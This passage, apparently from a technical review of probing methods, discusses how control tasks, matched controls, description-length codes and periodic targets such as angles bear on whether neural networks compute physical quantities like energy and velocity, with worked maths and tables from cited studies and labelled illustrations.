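With squared errors, error reduction equals R² if the control predicts the mean. If the control overfits, its error rises and the real probe looks better than it is. For example, a probe that is no better than guessing the mean has an R² of 0, but if its control's error is 1.5 times the variance, its error reduction is 1/3. GPT-2's linear probe for the populations of countries had the largest error of the six models compared, yet the highest error reduction, 0.372, which Liétard and colleagues attribute to a high control error.

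Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, avoided this distortion by using one control for all the networks they compared. They studied DreamerV3, LeWorldModel and TD-MPC2, another world model, on three simulated tasks: swinging up a pendulum, swinging up a pole on a moving cart, and reaching for a target with a two-jointed arm. MLP probes predicted the positions and velocities in each system. The control was an MLP of the same kind that received the true state from the simulator, learned shuffled targets, and then had to predict the real ones. They reported

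relative error = 100% × (probe's mean absolute error / control's mean absolute error)

When a control probe receives the true state but its targets are shuffled, it ends up guessing a typical value. A relative error of 100% means roughly that the probe did no better than guessing. This control therefore can't measure how much a probe can compute from the true state. The raw-input baseline can, because it gives the probe both the true state and the real target.

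In most conditions the relative errors were between 0% and 7% for positions and between 3% and 22% for velocities. These figures look worse than the corresponding R² values. If the distribution of a probe's errors has the same shape as the control's, a relative error of 22% corresponds to an R² of 1 − 0.22², or 0.95.

On the pole and cart, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also trained versions of TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel that saw only one video frame at a time. The relative error for velocity was about 130% in both, which is worse than guessing. A single frame contains almost no information about velocity, so the probes had little to learn and probably overfitted. They had 512 inputs for TD-MPC2 and 192 for LeWorldModel. The control had less opportunity to overfit because its only inputs were the five numbers of the true state. A shared control like this doesn't reproduce the overfitting of the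 probes it is meant to calibrate.

### A probe that obtains velocity by subtraction

With three frames of context, the relative error for velocity fell to about 11% for TD-MPC2 and 10% for LeWorldModel. The two results are not equally informative about the networks. LeWorldModel turns each frame into a separate vector, and for the version trained on video Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave the probe three successive vectors at once. If each vector contains the position x at its own moment, the probe can estimate velocity as

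v ≈ (x now − x one frame ago) / Δt

where Δt is the time between frames. The network need not have represented velocity anywhere.

They used three vectors because this model's representation covers a short run of frames, not a single moment. That makes sense for testing whether the state can be recovered from the representation, but it doesn't help decide whether the network or the probe computed the velocity. TD-MPC2's encoder combines its three frames into one vector, so recovering velocity from that vector is better evidence that the network computed it, although the vector could also hold three successive positions for the probe to subtract.

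Subtraction is a linear operation, so a probe restricted to weighted sums can still do it. Subtraction also magnifies errors. If the frames are 0.02 seconds apart and each position has an independent error of 1 millimetre, the estimated velocity has an error of about 7 centimetres per second. This may partly explain why velocities were harder to recover than positions.

An MLP probe for kinetic energy that receives vectors from three frames could subtract the positions and square the result, so it would score well even if the vectors contained only positions. It would also pass a shuffled-target control. The remedy is to probe one vector at a time, or to give a raw-input baseline the same three frames.

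### Control functions

Pimentel and colleagues proposed leaving the labels alone and changing the representation. Their control function c removes some of the information in h, and the gain is the information about the target that disappears with it:

gain = I(E; h) − I(E; c(h))

The comparison of BERT with fastText used a control function, c, that replaced each word's BERT vector with its fastText vector, so the gain measured how much context contributed.

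For the spring, c could discard the velocity and keep the position. If x and v are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, an ideal probe's R² for energy falls from 1 to 1/2. The drop is the same for the raw state, network A (which holds x + v and x − v) and network B (which also holds x² + v²). The gain from including velocity shows that energy depends on velocity, but not which network has computed the energy.

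Pimentel and colleagues had rejected the choice between "the representation encodes it" and "the probe learned it". Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the distinction with an identity for the probe's logarithmic loss:

loss = H(E) − I(E; h) + probe error

The loss can be low because the representation is informative or because the probe approximates the true relationship well. For a state-preserving layer, the first two terms cancel and the loss consists entirely of probe error. A difference in loss between two such layers therefore reflects only how well the probe learned to predict energy from each.

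Zhu and Rudzicz also argue that control tasks and control functions are equivalent when the randomisation is perfect. Their proof assumes that the control labels are independent of the representation. Shuffled energies meet this condition, but Hewitt and Liang's labels don't, because each label depends on the word and ELMo's vectors largely reveal the word. When Zhu and Rudzicz ranked more than 10,000 probe settings by each criterion, the rank correlations were only 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. They call this high agreement because accuracy-based and loss-based versions of the same criterion agreed no better, but that comparison mainly shows that all these rankings are noisy.

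### Other functions of the same state

A control for energy needs labels that follow a rule of similar difficulty, so that a probe able to compute energy could compute them too. For the spring, two candidates are x² − v² and xv, which are quadratic functions of x and v, like x² + v². In the sense used by Internò and colleagues, xv has the same curvature as energy, and so does x² − v² once it is halved. Neither is correlated with energy when x and v are independent and evenly spread over the same range around zero. For a pendulum, the counterpart of x² − v² is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy.

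If these functions decode as well as energy, nothing marks energy out, and its high score shows only that the state is there. The case for this control rests on the argument itself; the closest published experiment concerns computer programs, not physics. For x and v between −1 and 1, a linear probe has these R² scores:

| Layer | x² + v² | x² − v² | xv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
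| Four untrained ReLU units | 15/16 | 15/16 | 0 |
| Network B | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An ideal MLP probe scores 1 in all nine cases, so it can't show that network B favours energy. The control needs a probe with limited capacity and more than one alternative function. If xv were the only alternative, the four untrained units would seem to favour energy, but testing x² − v² shows that they work equally well for any weighted sum of x² and v².

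Bukowski and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a search for formulas. They fitted the known energy using a library of polynomial and trigonometric terms that included the ones needed. They said the good fit confirmed that the library could express energy, and warned against treating it as a discovery. A library containing x² and v² would fit x² − v² just as easily.

A probe can also recover energy more easily than other functions for reasons unrelated to training. Random squaring units, for example, make the total energy of many springs easier to recover than the difference between kinetic and stored energy. Similarly, averaging squared features over a full swing preserves only the energy, because x² − v² and xv oscillate around zero while x² + v² stays constant. The researcher should therefore test the same functions on an untrained copy of the network and check whether training increases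 energy's advantage.

### A matched control for programs

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, trained a language model on short programs that steer a robot around an 8 by 8 grid. The training text gave the grid before and after each program, but not the states in between. At points partway through a program, probes then predicted the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle.

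A good score could mean that the model follows the robot. It could also mean that the model only keeps a list of the instructions and the probe works out where they lead. Random labels would not separate these explanations, because they would destroy the rules that a probe could apply to the list. Jin and Rinard instead changed what the instructions mean, recomputed the robot's path and trained new probes on the original activations. One version swapped left and right turns. Another reassigned all five instructions, so that "turn right", for example, meant "move forward". A probe that works from a list of instructions should be able to learn the new meanings as well as the old ones. These are the scores in percent, combined over the three properties:

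| Probe | Real meanings | Left and right swapped | All reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One-layer MLP | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two-layer MLP | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Probes score higher on the real meanings throughout, and Jin and Rinard conclude that the probe's own learning can't explain the whole score. But the two-layer MLP scores 82.3% on the real meanings and 76.1% on meanings that the model never encountered. Without the control, a reader might have credited the whole 82.3% to the model.

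The larger gap in the last column is weaker evidence than it looks, because the full reassignment also gives the probe more to compute from the same list. Only two of the five original instructions turn the robot, and the two that pick up and put down markers don't change its position or direction. After the reassignment, four of the five turn it. Swapping left and right is the fairer control because it keeps the difficulty almost the same. It probably understates the model's contribution, though, since a probe can often get the swapped path by mirroring the real one. A matched function for energy should likewise be as hard to compute as energy, but not easy to derive from it.

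### When the representation helps with the control labels

In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) gave evidence that control accuracy depends on the model's weights as well as the probing method's capacity. They repeated the random-label task on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. An MLP probe's control accuracy was 69.6% on the trained model and 45.7% on the random one. Their own method, which trains a set of vectors placed before the text and has the model itself produce the label, scored 74.5% and 7.7%, respectively.

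Selectivity can then rank methods wrongly. On the trained model, the prompting method was the least selective of the three methods, with accuracy 19.8 points higher on the real task than on the control task. On the random model, however, it was barely more accurate than always guessing the most common part of speech, which suggests that it learns little grammar by itself.

GPT-2 can't have learned the control labels, since the researchers drew them at random. Its training could have helped a probe memorise them only by making words easier to identify. Hewitt and Liang had already used this dependence to compare layers of ELMo. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on the second layer than on the first (96.6% against 97.2%), but its control accuracy was six points lower on the second. They suggest that probes on the second layer rely less on the identity of each word. Selectivity is therefore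 most useful for comparing probes on the same representation, because across layers or networks it also reflects how easy the words are to identify.

Shuffled energies avoid this objection because no representation can help to predict them. Functions such as xv don't avoid it. For example, a network trained to predict the spring's kinetic energy a moment later needs

v′²/2 = (v² cos² Δt − 2xv sin Δt cos Δt + x² sin² Δt)/2

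and might well form x², v² and xv as separate activations. A linear probe would then score 1 on energy and on both alternatives. Energy wouldn't stand out, although the network had done all the squaring and left the probe only an addition. A lead for energy that appears with training is thus evidence that training made energy easier to read out, but a tie doesn't show that the probe did the nonlinear work. Linear probes on the raw input and the untrained copy can help to settle that: if they fail on all three functions, the products came from the trained network.

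## Counting the bits a probe needs

Control tasks and baselines compare probes' final scores, not the probe size or amount of training data needed to reach them. Researchers had noticed that both matter. Hewitt and Liang made probes more selective by shrinking them, and Zhang and Bowman separated trained from untrained networks by reducing the probe's training data. But they had to choose the probe size or the amount of data by hand.

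Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring this effort in bits. They calculate how many bits one person would need to send all the labels to another person who already has the network's representations. This number, the description length, reflects both the probe's errors and how hard the probe is to learn.

### Sending labels with the help of a probe

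Suppose Alice has the representations and the labels, while Bob has only the representations. If they share a trained probe, Alice can use short codes for labels that the probe considers likely and long codes for the others. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so a probability of 1/2 costs one bit and a probability of 1/8 costs three. All n labels together cost

L = −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ)

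which is the logarithmic loss that researchers usually train classifiers to minimise. Without a probe, Alice can give each of K possible labels a code of equal length, for a total of n log₂ K bits.

Bob doesn't start with Alice's probe, though, so the total has to include the bits needed to send it to him. Otherwise Alice could use a huge probe that had memorised every label, and the labels would seem to need no bits at all. The same accounting applies to any scientific law. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald gives the example of a table listing the heights from which someone dropped an object and the times it took to land. Alice can send the table in fewer bits by sending the coefficients of a second-degree polynomial that expresses Newton's law, then the heights, and only the small deviations of the times from the polynomial.

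Voita and Titov use two methods to include the cost of the probe. In the variational code, Alice sends the weights explicitly, but only as precisely as necessary. She and Bob agree beforehand on a probability distribution α for the weights. Training then produces a second distribution β, which is narrow for weights that have to be exact and wide for the rest. The total is

L = KL(β ∥ α) − ⟨Σ log₂ p_w(yᵢ | hᵢ)⟩

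where the average is over weights w drawn from β. The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures in bits how far β departs from α. For example, let α be a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A weight that has to be 0.5 give or take 0.1 costs 2.8 bits, and one that has to be 0.5 give or take 0.01 costs 6.1 bits. A weight that can stay at α costs nothing.

In the online code, Alice never sends any weights. She sends the first portion of labels with codes of equal length. She and Bob then each train a probe on that portion, using the same procedure and the same random seed, so they end up with identical probes. Alice uses this probe to send the next portion, both of them retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. If the portions end at t₁ < t₂ < … < t_S = n, and p_s is the probe trained on the first t_s labels, then

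L = t₁ log₂ K − Σₛ Σᵢ log₂ p_s(yᵢ | hᵢ)

where s runs from 1 to S − 1 and i runs from t_s + 1 to t_{s+1}. Here is a made-up run with 800 states of a spring, each labelled "high energy" or "low energy":

| Labels sent | Probe's training data | Bits per label | Bits for the portion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | none | 1.0 | 100 |
| 101–200 | first 100 | 0.6 | 60 |
| 201–400 | first 200 | 0.3 | 60 |
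| 401–800 | first 400 | 0.1 | 40 |

The total is 260 bits, compared with 800 without a probe. Suppose that a probe trained on all 800 labels would need only 0.05 bits per label, or 40 bits in all. Voita and Titov interpret the remaining 220 bits as the number needed to describe the probe. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes this quantity as the area between the learning curve and its final level. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) gives this interpretation some theoretical support by proving that the excess length of an online code is an upper bound on a description length for the trained weights.

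### Code lengths for real labels, random labels and untrained networks

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment on the language model ELMo, with about 950,000 labelled words and an MLP probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The random labels again stay the same for each word wherever it occurs. Code lengths are in thousands of bits, for the online code:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Code length, real labels | Code length, random labels |
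|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First contextual layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second contextual layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe is more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones, but the random labels take 1.7 times as many bits to encode. The variational code gives similar lengths and also removes units that the probe doesn't need. On the first contextual layer, it cut the probe's two hidden layers to 55 and 35 units for the real labels, but only to 272 and 260 for the random ones.

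The comparisons are robust to the choice of probe. Voita and Titov tried ten probes, with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. On the word vectors, eight of the ten were more accurate on the random labels, but the random labels always had the longer code. With real labels, the code was between 87,000 and 96,000 bits for the first contextual layer and between 107,000 and 116,000 for the second, so the first layer always had the shorter code. When they ranked the layers by accuracy instead, a different random seed could reverse the order. The code lengths for random labels varied more, from 696,000 to 1,016,000 bits on the second layer, so the method is better for ranking than for measuring the size of a gap.

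They then compared ELMo with a copy that kept the trained word vectors but had random weights in every later layer. These are the online code lengths for three grammatical tasks, in thousands of bits, with the first contextual layer in the last two columns:

| Task | Word vectors | Untrained layer | Trained layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 462 | 294 | 192 |
| Types of phrase | 1,149 | 1,081 | 570 |
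| Grammatical links between words | 175 | 106 | 74 |

Voita and Titov conclude that the untrained model gains at most half as much from context as the trained one. This is true of the compression ratio, which is the code length without a probe divided by the code length with one. Measured in bits saved relative to word vectors, the untrained layer saves 62% as much as the trained layer for parts of speech and 68% as much for grammatical links, but only 12% as much for phrases. Untrained layers can therefore shorten a code considerably, and an untrained baseline is still necessary.

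### From categories to a continuous quantity

Energy can take any value in a range, and writing out an exact real number could take infinitely many digits. Alice and Bob therefore have to agree on a precision δ, such as 0.001, and round every energy to it. The probe now outputs a probability density, and the probability of a rounded value is approximately the density times δ. A label then costs

−log₂ p(E | h) − log₂ δ

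The variational code raises the same issue for the probe's weights. As *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) points out, a density at an exact parameter value is not a probability, so a code must send parameters at a fixed, finite precision.

The simplest choice of density is a Gaussian centred on the probe's prediction, with variance σ². The average cost per label is lowest when σ² equals the probe's mean squared error, MSE, and is then

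½ log₂(2πe · MSE) − log₂ δ

If Alice ignores the representations and always predicts the mean, MSE is the variance of the energy. With a probe it is 1 − R² times that variance. Subtracting one cost from the other removes both δ and the variance:

saving per label = ½ log₂(1 / (1 − R²))

This saving does not subtract the bits needed to learn the probe. An R² of 1/2 saves half a bit per label, and an R² of 255/256 saves four. The linear probe on four untrained units, which has an R² of 15/16, saves two bits. For the spring with x and v between −1 and 1 and energies rounded to 0.001, the probe reduces the bits needed per label from 9.8 to 7.8.

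The formula assumes that σ² matches the variance of the probe's actual errors. A value four times too large adds about 0.5 bits per label, and one four times too small adds about 1.2, so underestimating the variance adds more bits than overestimating it by the same factor.

With the fixed variance that Xu and colleagues used, usable information is proportional to R². With a matched variance, near-perfect predictions count for more. Raising R² from 0.99 to 0.999 saves another 1.7 bits per label, almost as much as raising it from 0 to 15/16. Because the labels are rounded, no probe can save more than the 9.8 bits needed to encode a label without it. The formula becomes inaccurate as the probe's typical error approaches δ, so comparisons between layers need to use the same δ.

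### Why energy has a short code anyway

A probe can learn the energy formula very cheaply. Under standard conditions, learning a model with k adjustable numbers from n examples costs about

(k/2) log₂ n

bits. A general quadratic function of x and v has six coefficients, so with 10,000 examples the cost is about 40 bits. If the probe saves four bits on each of the 10,000 labels, it saves about 40,000 bits in total. Counting the cost of learning therefore does little to penalise a probe that calculates energy from position and velocity.

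Voita and Titov's random labels have long codes because no such short rule exists for them. Shuffled energies cannot be compressed at all, so they are no better a control for code length than for R². The useful comparison is with the same probe on the raw state:

advantage = L(E | raw state) − L(E | activations)

The following learning curves use invented numbers for illustration. They show how many bits per label an MLP probe saves, compared with coding the mean, on the raw state, on network A (which stores x + v and x − v) and on network B (which also stores x² + v²). The probe for each row is trained on the labels in the rows above.

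| Labels sent | Raw state | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 51–100 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 101–200 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 201–400 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 401–800 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 801–1,600 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Total bits saved** | **6,450** | **6,450** | **7,700** |

The probe on the raw state saves as many bits as the probe on network A, so network A's advantage is zero. Network B's advantage is 1,250 bits, because its probe doesn't have to learn to square anything. All three probes end with an R² of 1023/1024, so comparing final scores would not show this difference.

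Network B's advantage stops growing once the raw-state probe has learned the formula. After another 100,000 labels, the advantage would still be 1,250 bits, while each total would have grown by 500,000 bits. Researchers should therefore report the difference in bits, because its share of the total shrinks towards zero as labels are added.

Untrained units can also produce a positive advantage, so the researcher needs a third code length, from an untrained copy of the network. A negative advantage does not show that the network never computed the energy, because a probe might need more examples to decode the two dials than to learn x² + v². A large layer can also slow the probe down with thousands of irrelevant activations, whereas the raw state of a spring is two numbers. The untrained copy is a fairer comparison in this respect because it has as many activations as the trained network.

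### How much data should the code cover?

A code length is computed for a particular number of labels, and changing that number can change which representation looks best. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) showed this for the layers of ELMo in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*. The code for parts of speech was 12% shorter on the word vectors than on the first contextual layer with 461 examples, but 76% longer with 474,838.

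The same reversal can happen with energy. Suppose a fourth layer holds only a noisy copy of the energy, and a probe on it reaches an R² of 15/16 after 50 examples and never improves. In the illustration above, this layer saves two bits per label from the second row onwards. It is 50 bits ahead of the raw state after 200 labels but 150 bits behind after 400. A researcher who stopped at 200 labels would rank a layer with a noisy copy of the energy above one with the exact position and velocity.

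Whitney and colleagues suggest fixing the desired accuracy instead of the number of examples. The researcher chooses a tolerance ε for the loss per label and adds up only the loss above it:

surplus description length = Σ max(0, L(i) − ε)

Here L(i) is the expected loss of a probe trained on i examples. Once the learning curve falls below ε, further examples add nothing to the surplus. If the data run out first, the method gives only a lower bound. On ELMo with ε = 0.1, the second contextual layer had about 2.6 times the surplus of the first, and the probe on the word vectors never reached ε. Whitney and colleagues also propose a simpler measure, the number of examples a probe needs to reach ε.

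They recommend setting ε to the loss of a large model trained on the raw data, which guarantees that the task is possible. This works well for energy because a probe on the raw state can reach almost any accuracy. The result still depends on the choice of ε. If success in the illustration means saving four bits per label, the surplus is 750 bits for the raw state and 200 for network B, a difference of 550. The difference rises to 1,250 if success means saving five bits.

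Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, object that description length grows without limit as data accumulate. Surplus description length also grows without limit when ε is the lowest possible loss, although Whitney and colleagues had described it as bounded. In the (k/2) log₂ n formula, the length grows with n because more data let a probe determine its weights more precisely, and the additional digits take more bits. Setting ε above the lowest possible loss avoids the problem, because the sum stops when the probe's loss reaches ε.

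Pimentel and Cotterell prefer to ask how much a representation helps someone who has seen N labelled examples. They model this person as a Bayesian agent with prior beliefs θ about how to predict the target, which the examples d_N update. Their Bayesian mutual information is

I_θ(h → E | d_N) = H_θ(E | d_N) − H_θ(E | h, d_N)

where each H_θ is the agent's average logarithmic loss on new examples, first without the representation and then with it. Like usable information, this quantity can increase when a network processes its input. It can also be negative. In their experiments on labelling grammatical links in English, BERT and similar models made predictions worse than ignoring the representation when there were few examples, because the probes overfitted the large vectors.

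With unlimited data and a flexible enough agent, the measure converges to ordinary mutual information, which is the same for every layer that preserves the state. Differences that could indicate whether a network computed the energy therefore appear early in the curve. The columns of the illustration are rough estimates of the measure at each dataset size. After 50 examples, network B provides four bits per label and the raw state provides one, but after 800 both provide five. Plotting the whole curve shows this change without requiring a choice of dataset size or tolerance.

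The curve still depends on the choice of probe. *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching* reduces that dependence with an online code that can switch between probes as data accumulate, for example from a simple probe to a more flexible one. For energy, this would give the raw state the best available probe at every stage, making it a harder baseline to beat.

### Code lengths in physical settings

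As of early December 2026, no published study appears to use code length to probe for energy or any other continuous physical quantity. Researchers still mostly report R². For example, *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares linear and MLP probes for physical parameters and interprets a large gap between them as a sign that the information is entangled. Its control replaces the representations with random vectors. A probe can't calculate the parameters from random vectors, so the control can't distinguish reading a quantity from computing it.

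In the closest use of code length, Pagani, Cominelli and colleagues (2026) gave pure sine waves to Chronos-Bolt, a model that forecasts time series, and trained linear probes to sort the waves into frequency bands (*Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction*). In all four of the model's decoder blocks, the online code was close to 100% shorter than a code that uses the same number of bits for every label. With random labels, it was no shorter.

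They report no code length for the raw wave. A linear probe would probably do badly on it, because shifting a wave by half a cycle reverses the sign of every sample but leaves the frequency unchanged. So the model's layers likely did some of the nonlinear computation. Without a probe of an untrained copy for comparison, it is unclear how much of that computation depended on training.

Existing studies sometimes contain enough data to estimate a code length. *PhyLatent* (2026) reports how well linear probes recover the physical state in a simulated robot task, using different fractions of the training data. It compares LeWorldModel with a world model whose training included related physical targets:

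| Share of probe training data | R², LeWorldModel | R², PhyLatent |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.268 | 0.610 |
| 5% | 0.633 | 0.836 |
| 10% | 0.694 | 0.854 |
| 25% | 0.727 | 0.866 |
| 100% | 0.744 | 0.874 |

The R² values combine several quantities, but treating them as a single quantity gives a rough estimate. With all the data, the saving formula gives 0.98 bits per label for LeWorldModel and 1.49 for PhyLatent. An online code with portions ending at these five fractions would save 0.88 and 1.39 bits per label. Learning the probe therefore reduces the saving by about 0.11 bits per label in both models. PhyLatent's lead of 0.51 bits comes almost entirely from its higher final accuracy, so the code length adds little information beyond the final R² scores. It would be better evidence of where the computation happened if the study had also reported learning curves for the raw input and an untrained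 network.

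## Angles and other periodic quantities

A pendulum at 359° and a pendulum at 1° are in almost the same position, but the two numbers are 358 apart. A linear probe that has to predict the angle in degrees can therefore score badly on a layer that stores the angle perfectly. An MLP probe can score much better on the same layer without using any extra information.

### The score for a perfectly stored angle

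Let the angle θ be uniform between −π and π, where π is 180° in radians, and suppose that a layer holds cos θ and sin θ. These are the coordinates of a point on a circle of radius 1, and they determine the angle exactly. The best linear probe for θ depends on two averages:

⟨θ cos θ⟩ = 0

⟨θ sin θ⟩ = (1/2π) [sin θ − θ cos θ] from −π to π = 1

The first is zero because positive and negative angles cancel, so the cosine gets no weight. The variance of sin θ is 1/2 and the variance of θ is π²/3, which gives

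R² = 1² / (1/2 × π²/3) = 6/π² ≈ 0.61

The best linear probe for θ is θ̂ = 2 sin θ, in radians. It predicts 115° when the angle is 90°, and 2° when the angle is 179° and the pendulum is almost upside down. Linear probes for cos θ and sin θ each copy one activation, and both score 1.

The wrap-around causes nearly all of this loss. If the pendulum never swings more than 90° to either side, the same calculation gives 96/π⁴, or 0.99. A linear probe's score for θ therefore depends heavily on how far the pendulum swings.

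An MLP probe can raise R² by computing an arctangent, but it can't quite reach 1 because its output is continuous and θ jumps from π to −π. If the probe replaces the jump with a steep ramp covering a fraction f of the circle, its R² is about 1 − f, so a ramp 3.6° wide lowers R² by about 0.01. The gap between 0.61 for the linear probe and 0.99 for the MLP comes from the choice of target, as with the colours on the Othello board, but a researcher who saw it might conclude that the layer held the angle in a tangled form.

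A linear probe can also do better on θ if the layer holds faster waves. The Fourier series of θ is

θ = 2 (sin θ − sin 2θ / 2 + sin 3θ / 3 − …)

and with the first K waves the score is

R² = (6/π²) (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/K²)

A linear probe for θ scores 0.76 with two waves and 0.94 with ten, but needs about 60 to reach 0.99. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues found a similar effect with historical years in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026). Years don't repeat, but word vectors also store them as waves, and linear probes recovered the year more precisely when given more of the faster waves. Untrained units that receive cos θ and sin θ also produce faster waves, so a wide layer can raise the score for θ without any learning.

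A network that works from images could not store the pendulum's angle θ in a single activation. The image is the same after a full turn, so any activation must return to its starting value. The network's layers are continuous, so the activation also varies continuously with θ. The difference between its values at θ and θ + 180° changes sign over half a turn, so somewhere it is zero, and there the activation is the same for two opposite positions. Two activations avoid the problem. *On periodic distributed representations using Fourier embeddings* (2026) recommends periodic codes because they avoid the sharp discontinuity that degrees and radians have at the ends of the period.

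### When the network makes the circle

The scores reverse if the network's input is the plain number θ. These are the R² scores of linear probes for an angle uniform over the whole circle:

| What the probe receives | θ | cos θ | sin θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ as a plain number | 1 | 0 | 0.61 |
| θ after two untrained ReLU units | 1 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| cos θ and sin θ | 0.61 | 1 | 1 |

If linear probes score 1 for both cosine and sine on a later layer of such a network, the network computed the circle. Training may not be responsible for all of this, because the two units in the middle row, ReLU(θ) and ReLU(−θ), add up to |θ|, which is already close to a linear function of cos θ.

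The pendulum's potential energy, g(1 − cos θ), is linear in cos θ, so the cosine column also applies to it. A linear probe for potential energy scores 0 on the plain angle and 1 on any layer that holds the circle. The network may have formed that circle for reasons unrelated to energy, since gravity changes the angular velocity at a rate of −g sin θ and predicting the motion requires at least the sine.

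Most physics networks don't take an angle as input. If the input is the position of the pendulum's weight, at the end of a rod of length 1, its coordinates are (sin θ, −cos θ), so the input already contains the sine and cosine up to sign. Pixels can provide them almost as directly. If the weight is bright and the background is dark, the sum of each pixel's brightness times its horizontal position is proportional to the weight's horizontal position. This is a weighted sum of pixels, so a linear probe can compute it. Probes for cosines and sines therefore need raw-input and untrained-network baselines as much as probes for energy do.

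### Cosine and sine as targets

The standard practice is to train a probe with two outputs, ĉ for the cosine and ŝ for the sine, and to recover the angle as

θ̂ = atan2(ŝ, ĉ)

The function atan2 is an arctangent that uses the signs of both the predicted sine ŝ and the predicted cosine ĉ, because an ordinary arctangent of ŝ/ĉ gives the same result for 30° and 210°. The error is the shorter distance around the circle between the predicted and true angles, so 359° and 1° differ by 2°, and random guesses are wrong by 90° on average. If 359° and 1° are equally likely, a probe that outputs the angle directly will predict 180°, while one that outputs a cosine and a sine will predict about 0°.

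The angular error can be zero even when R² is below 1. Suppose a layer holds r cos θ and r sin θ, where r varies between 1 and 3 independently of the angle. The best linear probes for the cosine and sine have an R² of 12/13, because they can't divide by r. The angle from atan2 is still exact, because r scales both outputs equally.

*Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics* reports a layout much like this one. Its method, DySIB, compresses two successive video frames of a real pendulum into a short code and, without using physical labels, trains that code to predict the code for frames a moment later. When the code has two numbers, the direction from the centre corresponds to θ and the distance from the centre increases with the angular velocity.

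The study trained the network ten times at each code size, and its probes predicted the cosine and sine. These are the typical errors in the recovered angle, measured modulo 360°:

| Code | Random-feature probe, best run | Random-feature probe, average | MLP probe, best run | MLP probe, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 numbers | 1.62° | 15.79° | 0.28° | 13.49° |
| 8 numbers | 0.17° | 0.20° | 0.20° | 0.23° |

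With two numbers, some training runs went badly and raised the average error for both probes. In the best runs, the MLP's error is a little over one degree lower than the other probe's, which suggests a slightly distorted circle. With eight numbers, that advantage disappears. The study calls the random-feature probe linear, although its 512 fixed random units let it fit curves.

These errors show that a very short code preserved the angle, but not that the network computed it. The study didn't test a probe on the pixels, and a linear probe might already find the rod's direction there. The study also reports that total energy varies smoothly across the code, but this would be true of any smooth code for θ and ω.

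### The direction of a rolling ball

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) studied the direction in which a ball is moving, an angle that a network can't read from a single frame. They probed three sizes of V-JEPA 2, which learns by predicting its own representations of hidden parts of a video, and VideoMAE-v2, which learns by reconstructing the hidden pixels. Their simulated videos show one ball from above for two-thirds of a second. In 392 videos the ball rolls at constant speed, with every combination of eight directions, seven speeds and seven starting positions. In another 280 it accelerates from rest.

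Linear probes on activations averaged over the whole video could recover speed and the size of the acceleration from the earliest layers. They could reliably decode direction, with sine and cosine as targets, only from about a third of the way up the network. At the same depth, probes' accuracy at distinguishing physically possible videos from impossible ones rose from about 50% to between 85% and 95%. Joseph and colleagues call this part of the network the Physics Emergence Zone.

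Information about direction existed before that point, but it was scattered. In the 24-layer version of V-JEPA 2, probes on single image patches began to decode the direction between layers 7 and 8. At about this depth, a probe trained on one half of the frame also began to work on the other half, so the network had turned local traces of motion into a signal available across the frame.

As with force in the orbit transformer, the improvement with depth is good evidence that the network did this work. An intervention also supports this. Attention moves information between patches, and when Joseph and colleagues blocked it between nearby patches in these layers, the R² for direction fell from 0.97 to 0.14, while accuracy at classifying still images hardly changed. They don't compare the video models with untrained copies, so it is unclear how much of the improvement requires training.

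The early result for speed affects how to interpret a probe for energy. If speeds from 1 to 7 metres per second, in whole numbers, are equally common, a linear probe for kinetic energy would score an R² of about 0.96 on any layer where speed is easy to read, even if no unit computes a square.

Joseph and colleagues also conclude that the models don't derive acceleration from velocity, because the two become decodable at the same depth. But every accelerating ball in their videos starts from rest, so its average velocity during the video is proportional to its acceleration, and a probe for one is also a probe for the other.

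### A ring of units and dozens of probe directions

To see how individual units respond to direction, Joseph and colleagues fitted each unit's activation y with

y = β₀ + β₁ cos θ + β₂ sin θ

The unit's preferred direction, at which y is highest, is atan2(β₂, β₁). The preferred directions were disorganised in the first layer but covered the whole circle by layer 8. Units tuned to speed did not form a ring like this. The arrangement resembles that of motion-sensitive neurons in primate brains.

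If units follow this formula exactly, their responses to direction are all weighted sums of cos θ and sin θ, so they lie in a plane no matter how many units there are. But Joseph and colleagues conclude that direction occupies dozens of dimensions. As Jain and Wu did for position, they repeatedly trained a linear probe and removed the directions in activation space that it used, until the probes failed. They had to remove roughly 40 to 50 dimensions in the zone and up to 80 near the output.

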